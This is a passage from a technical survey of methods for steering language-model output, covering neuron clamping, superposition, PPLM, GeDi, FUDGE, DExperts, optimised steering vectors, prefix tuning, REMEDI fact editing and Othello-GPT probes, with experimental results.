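Geva and colleagues found a way to choose neurons without running any prompts. They multiplied each neuron's vector v_i by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show which words the neuron promotes. For one neuron in GPT-2, these included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". If a word's score is 0.5 per unit of activation, clamping the neuron's activation at 3 instead of 0 adds 1.5 to the word's logit, which multiplies its probability by about 4.5 relative to a word with a score of zero. This estimate ignores normalisation and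 any effect on later layers.

Not every neuron has such a clear list. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for 120 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 and could assign 37 per cent of the tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. Geva and colleagues thought the true share was higher because people miss patterns in isolated words and word fragments.

To control the model's output, they searched the lists by hand for neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They chose ten, about 0.01 per cent of the total, and fixed their activations at 3. They had GPT-2 continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of toxic continuations, as judged by an automatic scoring service, fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. A method that lowers the probability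 of words the model would favour if prompted to be toxic reduced the share to 37.2 per cent, with a perplexity of 23.9. Banning a list of words reduced it only to 46.9 per cent.

The choice of neurons mattered greatly. When Geva and colleagues used the automatic scoring service to select ten non-toxic neurons, the same clamp left toxicity at 52.7 per cent. Neurons that promote merely harmless words evidently reduce toxicity much less than neurons that promote words about safety and politeness.

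They had chosen to turn neurons up because they found that feed-forward layers usually displace the most likely next word by promoting other words above it, and seldom by pushing it down. This may help explain why Suau and colleagues could induce a concept by activating its expert units but couldn't remove it by setting those units to zero.

Clamping the ten neurons is also close to adding a fixed steering vector. Only a few neurons in a layer are strongly active for any token, so most of the ten would normally be near zero. Clamping them to 3 adds about 3v_i for each one, and the sum is nearly the same at every token. This sum combines directions that someone picked from lists of words, unlike a steering vector computed from the difference between two prompts.

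### Superposition

If a model spreads a property over many neurons, changing one of them affects only part of that property and may affect others too. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and encodes formality along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and sentiment along (0.8, −0.6). The two directions are at right angles, so the layer can represent both properties without interference. But changing either neuron alone changes both properties. Raising the first neuron by 1, for example, changes formality by 0.6 and sentiment by 0.8. Adding the vector (0.6, 0.8) changes formality by 1 and leaves sentiment alone.

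Superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons, makes matters worse because the properties' directions can't all be at right angles. If the same layer also encodes tense along (0, 1), adding the formality vector changes tense by 0.8. A large network has room for many directions that are almost at right angles, and most properties are irrelevant to any given sentence, so the overlaps may do little harm in normal use. But a strong edit at every token can make them noticeable. In general, directions give better control than single neurons, but editing along them can still have side effects.

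The neuron experiments provide some evidence for both kinds of mixing. Bau and colleagues erased parts of their English–Spanish system to see what the translations depended on. Erasing the 50 most important neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, and erasing just five directions, found by comparing separately trained systems, lowered it by about 15. Those directions mostly encoded which word the system was reading, information that was evidently spread over many neurons.

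In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, Suau and colleagues compared the top 1 per cent of units for different concepts. Of the units in the set for "chair" or the set for "table", both in the sense of furniture, 46 per cent were in both sets, compared with about 0.5 per cent for two random sets of this size. Some of the shared units may respond to a single property, being furniture, but clamping them to make the model write about chairs would probably make it write about tables too. Among Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capital cities, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

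Steering with a single neuron works best when training happened to align that neuron with the wanted property. This seems to have happened with sentiment in a model trained only on reviews, and to a lesser degree with tense in translation. In 2023, some of the researchers who developed activation addition also redirected a maze-solving agent by changing a single channel of its network. Experimenters can't count on finding such a unit for an arbitrary property such as politeness or an interest in weddings.

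### Single dimensions in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work has returned to small edits because changing a whole vector can disturb more than necessary. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) applied the idea of knowledge neurons to models that process images and text. Editing the neurons it identified suppressed the target knowledge more effectively than editing those found by competing methods. One competing method disturbed other knowledge less but also suppressed the target less, so greater precision may weaken the effect.

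Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, compared steering single dimensions with larger edits, using Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion weights, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without steering, the model answered 70.52 per cent correctly. Two methods that edit all 128 dimensions of an attention head raised this to 71.56 and 73.70 per cent. Feng and colleagues then steered every fourth dimension of the head separately. Some reduced accuracy and others had little effect, but dimension 84 alone raised it to 74.53 per cent. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it.

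The winning dimension was the best of about 32 tried, which weakens this as evidence for single dimensions because the best of many attempts usually looks better than it would on new questions. It beat the stronger whole-head method by only 0.83 points. The gain may also have come from a shift towards answering "yes". In the example that Feng and colleagues analysed, dimension 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If the model had been answering "no" too often, this would raise accuracy without improving its understanding of the questions.

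There is also no strong reason to expect dimension 84 to have a meaning of its own, since the 128 dimensions of an attention head, like those of the residual stream, have no privileged basis. The dimension may work simply because its fixed output vector has a large component in the direction of "yes".

AUSteer, the method that Feng and colleagues built on these results, edits up to 100 dimensions rather than one. To choose them, it takes pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each dimension's activation is higher for the good answer. It selects the dimensions with the most consistent differences and scales their activations up or down, changing the more consistent ones more. Feng and colleagues report better results than methods that edit hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But AUSteer is much closer to a steering vector with most of its entries at zero than to the clamp on the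 sentiment neuron.

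## Steering text with gradients: Plug and Play Language Models

An experimenter has to find the right neuron before clamping it, but gradients remove the need for this search. A backward pass can compute how to change every activation at once to raise any score that changes smoothly with the activations. The score could be, for example, the probability that the next word comes from a list of science words. Dathathri and colleagues adapted this idea from a method for generating images to build the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM).

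### The image ancestor

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted an image generator to produce any chosen kind of picture without retraining. They combined the generator with a separate network, usually a ready-made classifier, that scores how well a picture fits the wanted class. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x)

Here x is an image and a is the wanted attribute. The term p(x) is the probability of the image among images in general, and p(a|x) is the classifier's probability that the image has the attribute. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because it omits a factor that is the same for every image.

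Both terms are necessary because classifiers can be badly wrong about unnatural images. Suppose a meaningless pattern gets a score of 0.99 for "piano", and a photograph of a piano gets 0.8. A search that used only the classifier would choose the pattern. If the pattern is a million times less probable as an image than the photograph, the product of the two terms is about 800,000 times larger for the photograph.

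The search starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts it:

x_new = x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(a|x) + noise

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. The first step makes the image more realistic, the second makes it fit the class better, and the noise adds variety. Nguyen and colleagues showed that setting ε₁ and the noise to zero gives the earlier methods known for producing "fooling" images, which a classifier labels confidently but people can't recognise.

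Their better versions search over the generator's latent vectors instead of pixels. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the generator to the latent vector. All the weights stay fixed, so users can swap in a different classifier. A generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, produced images of ballrooms and jail cells when the experimenters attached a classifier for types of place. They expected the approach to work for other kinds of data. One of them, Jason Yosinski, later helped develop PPLM.

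### Generating one token

In PPLM, x is a text, GPT-2 supplies p(x), and an attribute model supplies p(a|x). An attribute model is a small scorer of how well text shows a wanted property. The method edits the key-value cache H. If the text so far is "The potato" and the wanted topic is science, PPLM generates the next token as follows:

1. A forward pass through GPT-2 gives the ordinary probabilities p for the next token.
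2. The attribute model computes a score, log p(a|x), from GPT-2's output.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of this score with respect to the cached keys and values.
4. The program adds a small step along the gradient to an edit ΔH, which starts at zero. It then repeats the process from the first step with the edited cache, making three updates in all for a topic and ten for a sentiment.
5. A final forward pass with the cache H + ΔH gives new probabilities p̃.
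6. The program blends p̃ with p, draws one of the ten most likely tokens and appends it to the text.

With g for the gradient of log p(a|H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, the update in the fourth step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

where α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, calculated separately for each layer. The exponent γ controls how strongly the gradient's length affects the step. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues set γ to 1, which gives every step the length α however steep the gradient is. With α at 0.03, ten updates can move a layer's cache by at most 0.3 before each new token.

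"Plug and Play Language Models" changes this rule for topics, because a science text needs a science word somewhere but not in every position. It divides the current gradient by a power of the length of the longest gradient so far. If the current gradient is a tenth as long as the longest one, the step is a tenth as long as the longest gradient's step would be, so the method steers less where a topic word would fit badly. For topics, it also edits only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which made the text more fluent.

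### The two attribute models

The simpler attribute model is a list of words w₁ to w_k and needs no training. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to those words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + … + p(w_k) )

The list for space has only 18 entries, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". Raising the probability of listed words also brought in related words. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word in the text. A program that only raised the output probabilities of listed words would not directly favour these unlisted words.

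Sentiment is harder to capture in a list of words, so the second attribute model is a single-layer classifier with only about 1,000 weights per attribute. It averages GPT-2's final output vectors over all positions and predicts the sentiment from the average. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on film reviews, but it also worked on openings unrelated to film, such as "The potato" and "The country".

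The classifier scores the text with the next token included, but sampling that token has no useful gradient. PPLM therefore feeds GPT-2 an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "bad" has 0.3, the input is 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "bad". No real word has this embedding, so the estimate is biased, but the average changes smoothly with the cache and therefore has a gradient.

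Users can combine attributes by adding their log scores, but the results can be strange. One sample, steered by word lists for winter, politics and kitchens and a classifier for positive sentiment, moved from Russian oil legislation to the pleasures of frozen food.

### Keeping the text fluent

Optimizing the attribute score alone would soon push GPT-2 towards unnatural text that still scores highly, the equivalent of fooling images. PPLM has two safeguards against this, which serve the same purpose as the realism term in the image method.

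One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited and unedited probabilities, which measures how much they differ and is zero if they are identical. The program multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and includes it in the score before computing the gradient, so each update balances strengthening the attribute against staying close to GPT-2's normal predictions.

The other safeguard, geometric-mean fusion, applies after the updates. The program draws the token from

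p_final = (1/β) p̃^γ_gm p^(1−γ_gm)

where β makes the probabilities sum to one and γ_gm is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the edit has raised a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. With γ_gm at 0.9, the blend gives about 0.12 before the division by β. A word with a probability of 0.2 both before and after the edit keeps its 0.2. Fusion therefore holds back words that GPT-2 would normally consider very unlikely.

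Dathathri and colleagues also used the attribute model to rerank finished texts. They generated ten at a time, discarded the repetitive ones and kept those with the highest attribute scores. Reranking doesn't require editing the activations, so they tested reranking and activation editing separately and together.

### Results on topic and sentiment

The tests used the 345M version of GPT-2. For topics, each variant produced 420 texts from seven word lists and 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on". For sentiment, each produced 90 texts from 15 openings. Human annotators compared pairs of texts on the desired attribute and rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

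| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Wanted sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Edited activations only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, editing the activations accounts for nearly all of the gain. Reranking does little because GPT-2 seldom writes about the wanted topic by chance, so often none of the ten samples is on topic. With both techniques, success ranged from 27.2 per cent for military texts to 69.4 per cent for politics, which GPT-2 wrote about 20 per cent of the time without steering.

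The edits worked less well for sentiment. Editing activations alone did slightly worse than choosing the best of ten ordinary samples, and fluency dropped by three quarters of a point. The edits helped much more with positive texts, raising success from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent, than with negative ones, where it rose from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent. The headline figure of 73.7 per cent depends on combining the edits, which make suitable texts more common, with reranking, which selects them. A separate automatic classifier found a smaller improvement, from 52.2 per cent for unmodified GPT-2 to 78.8 per cent for the full method.

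The main competitor was CTRL. Keskar, McCann and colleagues, in *CTRL* (2019), put a control code in front of each training text so that the model learned the probability of a text given its code, p(x|c). According to *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021), this took 140 gigabytes of text. CTRL had suitable codes for five of the seven topics but none for military or space. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used its code for reviews with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0.

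CTRL's texts were on topic 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for the full PPLM method in the main test and 56.0 per cent in a direct comparison on the five shared topics. With only 100 CTRL texts, that six-point gap could easily be chance. CTRL did somewhat better on sentiment, with 76.7 per cent against PPLM's 70.0 per cent. A word list or a tiny classifier attached to an existing model therefore roughly matched a model nearly five times larger that was trained for control, although PPLM had the advantage of choosing from ten samples.

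Weighted decoding did worse than PPLM on both tasks. It scored 35.7 per cent on topics, against 47.8 per cent for PPLM in the same comparison, and 18.9 per cent on sentiment, against 61.1 per cent for PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the activations is more effective than reweighting the output. Their evidence supports this only for the simple forms of reweighting they tried.

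### What happens at high strength

The step size α sets the strength of control. With the opening "The potato" and the science word list, α = 0.005 gave a plain description of a food crop, and α = 0.02 gave a report on scientists studying potato genes. At 0.05, the text soon repeated "experiment" endlessly. Such repetition maximises the word-list score, which rises with the probability of listed words at every step. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented much of the repetition.

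Unlikely combinations of topic and prompt needed two or three times the usual strength. Dathathri and colleagues judged the results fluent and sensible, but only some were. Given the prompt "The pizza" and the religion word list, the model described the pizza as a symbol of the love of God. With the space list, it wrote a restaurant notice about "outdoor space space".

### Detoxification

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer toxicity classifier and followed its gradient downwards. They tested the method, without reranking, on ten adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Four volunteers labelled the results. Toxic texts fell from 318 out of 500 (63.6 per cent) to 23 out of 500 (4.6 per cent), with a large drop for every trigger.

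The results for ordinary prompts were mixed. Each prompt was the name of a group of people, with 50 texts generated before steering and 50 after. The share of toxic texts fell from 10 to 6 per cent for "Asians" and from 12 to 4 per cent for "Jews", but rose from 8 to 10 per cent (four texts to five) for "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant, so they aren't good evidence that PPLM either reduced or increased toxicity.

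A larger test, in *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), found almost no benefit on ordinary prompts. It applied PPLM to a larger GPT-2 and generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 non-toxic prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 51.8 per cent with PPLM and 52.0 per cent without it. PPLM thus seems to work well against attacks that make most of the output toxic, but much less well against the occasional toxicity of normal use.

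### The cost of gradients

With ten updates, PPLM needs about 21 passes through the language model for each token (ten forward, ten backward and a final one forward), while ordinary generation needs one. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured the difference in speed in *GeDi*, using GPT-2-XL and texts of 256 tokens. Unsteered generation took 0.060 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.116 seconds, about 52 times as long. At these speeds, one text takes 15 seconds without steering and more than 13 minutes with PPLM.

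Outside researchers also could not apply PPLM to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, because OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface that returned text and some output probabilities. Both problems encouraged researchers to return to the output probabilities and look for better ways to change them.

### GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

All three methods use a second, usually smaller, model to adjust the main model's next-token probabilities without changing the main model's activations. They differ in how they calculate the adjustment.

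GeDi's second model is a GPT-2 with 345 million weights, fine-tuned to follow control codes, much like CTRL. At each step, it predicts the next token once with the wanted code and once with the opposite code. For example, "wonderful" might have a probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative code. If the text so far is neutral, Bayes' rule gives a 75 per cent chance that a text continuing with "wonderful" is positive. "Cinematic" might have a probability of 0.02 under both codes, which gives 50 per cent. GeDi raises these percentages to a chosen power and multiplies them by the main model's probabilities. With a power of 2, the probability of "wonderful" relative to "cinematic" rises by a factor of 2.25.

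Comparing the two codes also removes the bias of the training data. A model fine-tuned on film reviews gives words such as "cinematic" a higher probability under both codes, so the increase cancels out. Subtracting average latent vectors removes a shared background from a smile vector for the same reason.

An ordinary classifier would have to evaluate each of the 50,257 possible next tokens separately, while GeDi gets all the values from two forward passes. With GPT-2-XL, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 33 times faster than PPLM. Human raters also judged that it controlled sentiment slightly better. On continuations of book passages, where 5 was the most positive score, GeDi scored 3.65 when steering towards positive text and 1.98 towards negative text, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. CTRL scored 2.86 and 2.90, so its codes had no useful effect, and about 30 per cent of its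 texts resembled Amazon reviews. CTRL had probably done better in the earlier test because an opening such as "The chicken" can easily begin a review.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, dealt with a different weakness. PPLM's attribute models look only one token ahead, but a good next word may just prepare for a later one. FUDGE uses the formula

P(next token | text, a) ∝ P(a | text + next token) × P(next token | text)

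in which the first factor on the right is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. To learn this, its classifier trains on beginnings of texts, each labelled according to how the whole text turned out. In one sample about space, FUDGE wrote about a "mysterious ship", which wasn't on the word list but led naturally to the listed word "Earth".

FUDGE and PPLM each generated 420 texts from PPLM's seven topics and 20 openings, without reranking. Raters judged 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45 per cent of PPLM's. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate its texts, while PPLM took a few hours. Yang and Klein also tested both methods on completing Shakespeare's closing couplets from their first lines. FUDGE produced a second line with the right metre, rhyme and ending in 44 per cent of cases, and PPLM in none. FUDGE's classifiers took the text itself as input, whereas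 PPLM's used GPT-2's last layer, where they could hardly detect metre or rhyme, so their gradients were of little use.

These results weaken the earlier conclusion about output probabilities. Simple weighted decoding, which only favours listed words at the next position, also performed poorly in Yang and Klein's tests and often repeated those words. FUDGE adjusts the same probabilities but uses a better prediction of what will follow, so the quality of the signal evidently matters at least as much as where the method applies it.

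DExperts takes its signal from two fine-tuned language models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new logits are

z_new = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

If a word has a logit of 3 in the main model, 1 in the expert and 2 in the anti-expert, an α of 2 lowers the main model's logit to 1. The formula resembles adding a mean-difference vector, but it works on word scores and computes a new difference at every step.

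When Liu and colleagues used DExperts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell to 12.8 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent with GeDi. The DExperts text had a perplexity of 32.4, almost the same as PPLM's 32.6 and well below GeDi's 60.0. They also steered a small version of GPT-3 through its public interface, using only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent. To test sentiment, they used neutral prompts that GPT-2 continued positively half the time. Steering towards positive text raised this share to 94.5 per cent with DExperts but only 52.7 per cent with PPLM.

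These comparisons all come from developers of competing methods, who may have tuned PPLM less carefully than their own. But three separate groups found PPLM slow or too computationally demanding to test in full, and its weak sentiment result is consistent with the original experiments, where editing activations alone had a modest effect.

The newer methods need more preparation than PPLM's word lists, which require no training. GeDi and DExperts need additional language models, and Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's topic classifier on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) objected that PPLM and GeDi both depend on a trained classifier, but in PPLM this is true only of the second attribute model. Their own method also avoids training. It raises the output score of every word in proportion to its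 similarity to a chosen keyword, as measured by ready-made word embeddings.

Some researchers continued to use gradients. In *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022) applied a similar procedure to BART, a model that reads a text and reproduces it. By editing BART's last hidden layer as it reproduced a review, they could change the review's sentiment while keeping much of its content. They used the altered reviews to test other classifiers. Each new text required about 100 gradient steps.

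## Steering vectors found by optimisation

*Plug and Play Language Models* repeats its gradient search for every token. Gradient descent can instead find a single vector z in advance, which the experimenter adds to the activations h whenever the model runs. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, and generating text with z takes almost no extra compute because it needs no further backward passes.

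### A vector for every sentence

In 2019, Nishant Subramani, Samuel Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho published *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* at NeurIPS. They wanted to know whether a model trained only to continue text could produce any given sentence when given the right vector. Such systems usually train an encoder to turn sentences into vectors, but Subramani and his co-authors searched for each sentence's vector directly. With LSTM language models of moderate size, they recovered sentences almost perfectly. The NeurIPS reviewers already described the question as whether one can "steer" a pretrained model to a given sequence.

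Li and Liang (2021) pointed out in *Prefix-Tuning* that this approach is limited because each vector is specific to one sentence and could only be used to reconstruct it.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved the method to a transformer, the smallest GPT-2, and called the result a steering vector. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they looked for

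ẑ = argmax_z Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t, z)

where x_<t stands for the tokens before x_t. The search starts from a random z and takes up to 500 gradient steps. Each step runs GPT-2 on the target sentence, computes the gradient of the sum with respect to z alone, and moves z along it. To test the result, they gave GPT-2 only a start token and the vector, and took the most likely token at each step. If z makes every correct token the most likely one in its place, GPT-2 writes the sentence exactly.

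They tried this on 64 sentences from each of four sources (film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia), some over 100 words long. A BLEU score of 100 means a perfect match with the target. GPT-2's twelve layers are numbered from 0 here.

| Where they added z | At which positions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | All | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.80 |
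| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | First only | 99.25 |
| Every layer | All | 100.0 |
| Every layer | First only | 91.72 |
| Just before the output matrix | All | 6.72 |

The near-perfect scores for the first position show that a single edit can make GPT-2 produce a whole sentence with its words in the right order. The model receives the vector once, at the start token, and later positions can access it only through attention in the remaining layers.

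Adding z at the output fails because W(h + z) = Wh + Wz, where W is the output matrix, so z gives each word in the vocabulary a bonus that doesn't change from step to step. It can favour the words of the sentence but can't change which of them should come next. Adding z after the feed-forward part of the last layer did just as badly, with a score of 6.29. Adding it just before that feed-forward part gave a score of 86.04. One nonlinear step is evidently enough for the same vector to have different effects at different positions.

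Subramani and colleagues are less certain why the embedding is a poor place. They suspect that it holds only low-level information about words.

### How much the vector stores

A perfect score doesn't prove that the vector relies on GPT-2's knowledge of language, because the vector might store the sentence itself. It is large enough to do so, since its 768 entries take up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits each, and a 128-word sentence takes about 896 bytes as plain text.

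To test whether the vectors merely store tokens, Subramani and colleagues repeated the search on sentences from books with their tokens shuffled, and on strings of random tokens. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random strings. If the vectors only stored tokens, recovery would be equally good for all three, so they must rely partly on what GPT-2 has learned about normal text. When the vectors were shortened to 384 free numbers, the score fell to 83.29, and with 192 it fell to 43.43, mostly because long sentences no longer fitted.

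Other tests suggested that the space of these vectors has some structure. For 63 of 64 sentences, eight searches from different random starting points all succeeded. A plotted subset of the vectors formed one tight cluster per sentence, and the average of a sentence's eight vectors usually still produced that sentence. The similarity of two sentences' vectors, measured by the angle between them, had a correlation of about 0.52 with human judgements of how similar the sentences were, compared with 0.26 for averages of GPT-2's ordinary activations and 0.77 for a model trained to compare sentences.

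But when Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors whose entries had the same means and variances as those of 4,000 real steering vectors, only five produced complete sentences. The others produced single words or fragments, such as "kitchen" and "item link". Unlike a GAN, GPT-2 was not trained on random vectors.

### Arithmetic on sentiment

Subramani and colleagues then used the vectors for the same arithmetic that others had used on faces. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a steering vector for each, and subtracted one average from the other. To turn a negative sentence positive, they computed

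z_new = z_sentence + λ(z̄_positive − z̄_negative)

and let GPT-2 generate from z_new. The term in brackets is a mean-difference vector, and λ is its coefficient.

With λ at 0.5 or 1, "the desserts were very bland" was unchanged. At 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty." Sentences seem to occupy a region of the space rather than a single point, so a small shift often has no visible effect. Larger shifts can lose the content. "It was delicious!" became "it was a very bad night," and as λ increased, the output for "the taste is excellent!" repeated "bitter" before becoming "the taste is unpleasant." Turning negative sentences positive worked better than the reverse.

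A separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU measured how much of the original wording remained. The method balanced the two about as well as several autoencoders, including one that other researchers had trained for the task with labelled data. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, although they used the full training set and a different test set. The vector arithmetic was still competitive with only 10 labelled sentences per class.

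Subramani and colleagues also tried 19 other changes of style, with λ set to 0.25, and scored each output by the single words it shared with the correct answer. This score is weak evidence for some of the tasks. For example, one task moves a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back, so an unchanged copy of the input would share every word with the correct answer.

By 2022, researchers had already used the term "steering vector", added a fixed vector to a frozen transformer's activations, and subtracted one group's average from another's. They did not yet have a way to find a steering vector without training. The sentiment direction required 200 separate searches, up to 100,000 forward and backward passes in total, and each sentence to be rewritten needed its own search. Averaging GPT-2's ordinary activations over the same 200 sentences would take 200 forward passes. Turner and colleagues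 later acknowledged that others had added vectors to residual streams before them, and claimed only to be the first to find such vectors without optimisation.

In their 2022 experiments, Subramani and colleagues also had the narrower aim of reproducing or rewriting a known sentence. They did not use the sentiment vector to change how GPT-2 continued an ordinary prompt.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

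Another line of work also used gradient descent to find vectors for a frozen model, but put them in new positions instead of adding them to existing ones. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, called these vectors soft prompts. A soft prompt puts k trainable vectors in front of the input, so that an input of n tokens becomes

[p₁, …, p_k, e₁, …, e_n]

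where e₁ to e_n are the normal embeddings. Training adjusts only p₁ to p_k, and the goal is a whole task, such as answering yes-or-no questions, for which there are many labelled examples.

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on eight language-understanding tasks using T5, a family of models that read one text and write another. Soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models but equally well on the model with 11 billion weights. A five-vector prompt for that model has 20,480 numbers, and even a single vector gave strong results. Some trained vectors stayed close to the words they had started from, but Lester and colleagues could not find any meaning in the rest.

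Li and Liang's prefix tuning goes further inside the model. It also adds positions at the front, but it trains their activations in every layer:

h_i = P_i if position i belongs to the prefix, and h_i = LM(x_i, h_<i) otherwise

In GPT-2, these activations are keys and values, so a trained prefix adds entries to the key-value cache. *Plug and Play Language Models* instead changes the entries the text has already produced.

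Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. With the 345M version of GPT-2, a prefix of 250,000 numbers scored 69.7 BLEU, compared with 68.2 for fine-tuning all the weights. Training ten vectors at the embedding layer alone scored 62.2. Prefix tuning therefore benefits from access to the deeper layers, as the steering vectors of Subramani and colleagues did. On summarising news articles, prefix tuning scored slightly lower than fine-tuning.

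Prefix tuning comes close to activation addition in how it chooses starting values. With little training data, random numbers worked badly, while activations that GPT-2 had computed from real words worked much better, even if the words were irrelevant, such as "elephant". Li and Liang thus inserted recorded activations into a model, but only as a starting point for gradient descent.

A vector added to an existing stream directly changes the computation at that position, while an added position influences the text only as much as attention heads weight it against all the other positions. Subramani and colleagues compared the two methods on their own task. One trained vector in an extra position at the embedding recovered sentences from books with a score of 81.7, and ten vectors raised the score to 98.7. They described these results as much lower than the result for a single vector in the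 middle layers. That is fair for one extra position, but with ten the gap is about a point.

Extra positions also take up room in the input, and a steering vector adds none. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, lists slower generation as a drawback of soft prompts. Li and Liang, however, measured hardly any slowdown, because graphics processors handle the whole prefix in parallel.

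### Editing a fact in GPT-J

*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, a method that avoids a new search for every vector. REMEDI trains a converter once, and the converter then turns any short description into a vector that changes what the model writes about one person or thing.

Suppose the prompt is "John went to work at" and the new fact is that John plays the oboe. REMEDI runs the model on the words "plays the oboe" and averages the activations to get h_attr. It then replaces the activations at the token "John", in one layer, with

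h′ = h_John + W h_attr + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the trained parts. Because a probe may pick up information that the model never uses, Hernandez and colleagues trained W and b on the effect of the edit instead, with the loss

L = −log p(new answer) + λ₁ log p(old answer) + λ₂ KL

Lowering L makes the new answer ("the concert hall") more likely and the old one less likely. The last term penalises changes to the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer. Without it, the edit might make the model write "the concert hall" everywhere.

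Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by giving it a sentence from someone's biography and having it pick the person's occupation from 28 options. GPT-J was right 55 per cent of the time. When REMEDI also added a vector computed from the same sentence to the person's name, accuracy rose to 71 per cent. With the vector but without the sentence in the prompt, accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the name alone, so a single edit at one token could replace the text. But the comparison favours REMEDI, because the converter had been trained on 5,000 biographies with the correct occupations, while GPT-J had not been trained on the task.

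The second experiment replaced well-known facts with false ones. Stating the false fact in the prompt made GPT-J prefer the new answer to the old one in 80.2 per cent of cases. REMEDI achieved this in 98.2 per cent of cases, and ROME, which edits the weights, in all of them. ROME also changed about 21 per cent of the answers about similar subjects. REMEDI changed none of these because the user applies its vector only to the chosen name, but the user has to apply it every time.

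The edits also changed other attributes of the subject. When an edit to GPT-J's activations encoded that Leonhard Euler worked in opera, the model described him as a composer born in Venice. Opera and Italy often appear together in ordinary text, so the vector added both, much as the early smile vector also made faces more female. On a score for how much of the original description survived, REMEDI got 24.8, compared with 40.5 for stating the fact in the prompt.

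REMEDI falls between the optimised vectors of Subramani and colleagues and activation addition. It computes each new vector from the model's activations on a piece of text, which takes one forward pass, but it puts those activations through a trained matrix before adding them.

### From gradients to addition in Othello-GPT

Research on a small board-game model also moved from optimised edits to simple addition. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on sequences of random legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip the discs they enclose. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, with no description of the board, and the model learned to predict legal next moves.

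Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes worked poorly, but probes with one nonlinear layer were nearly always right. To test whether the model used this information, they picked a board with one disc changed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

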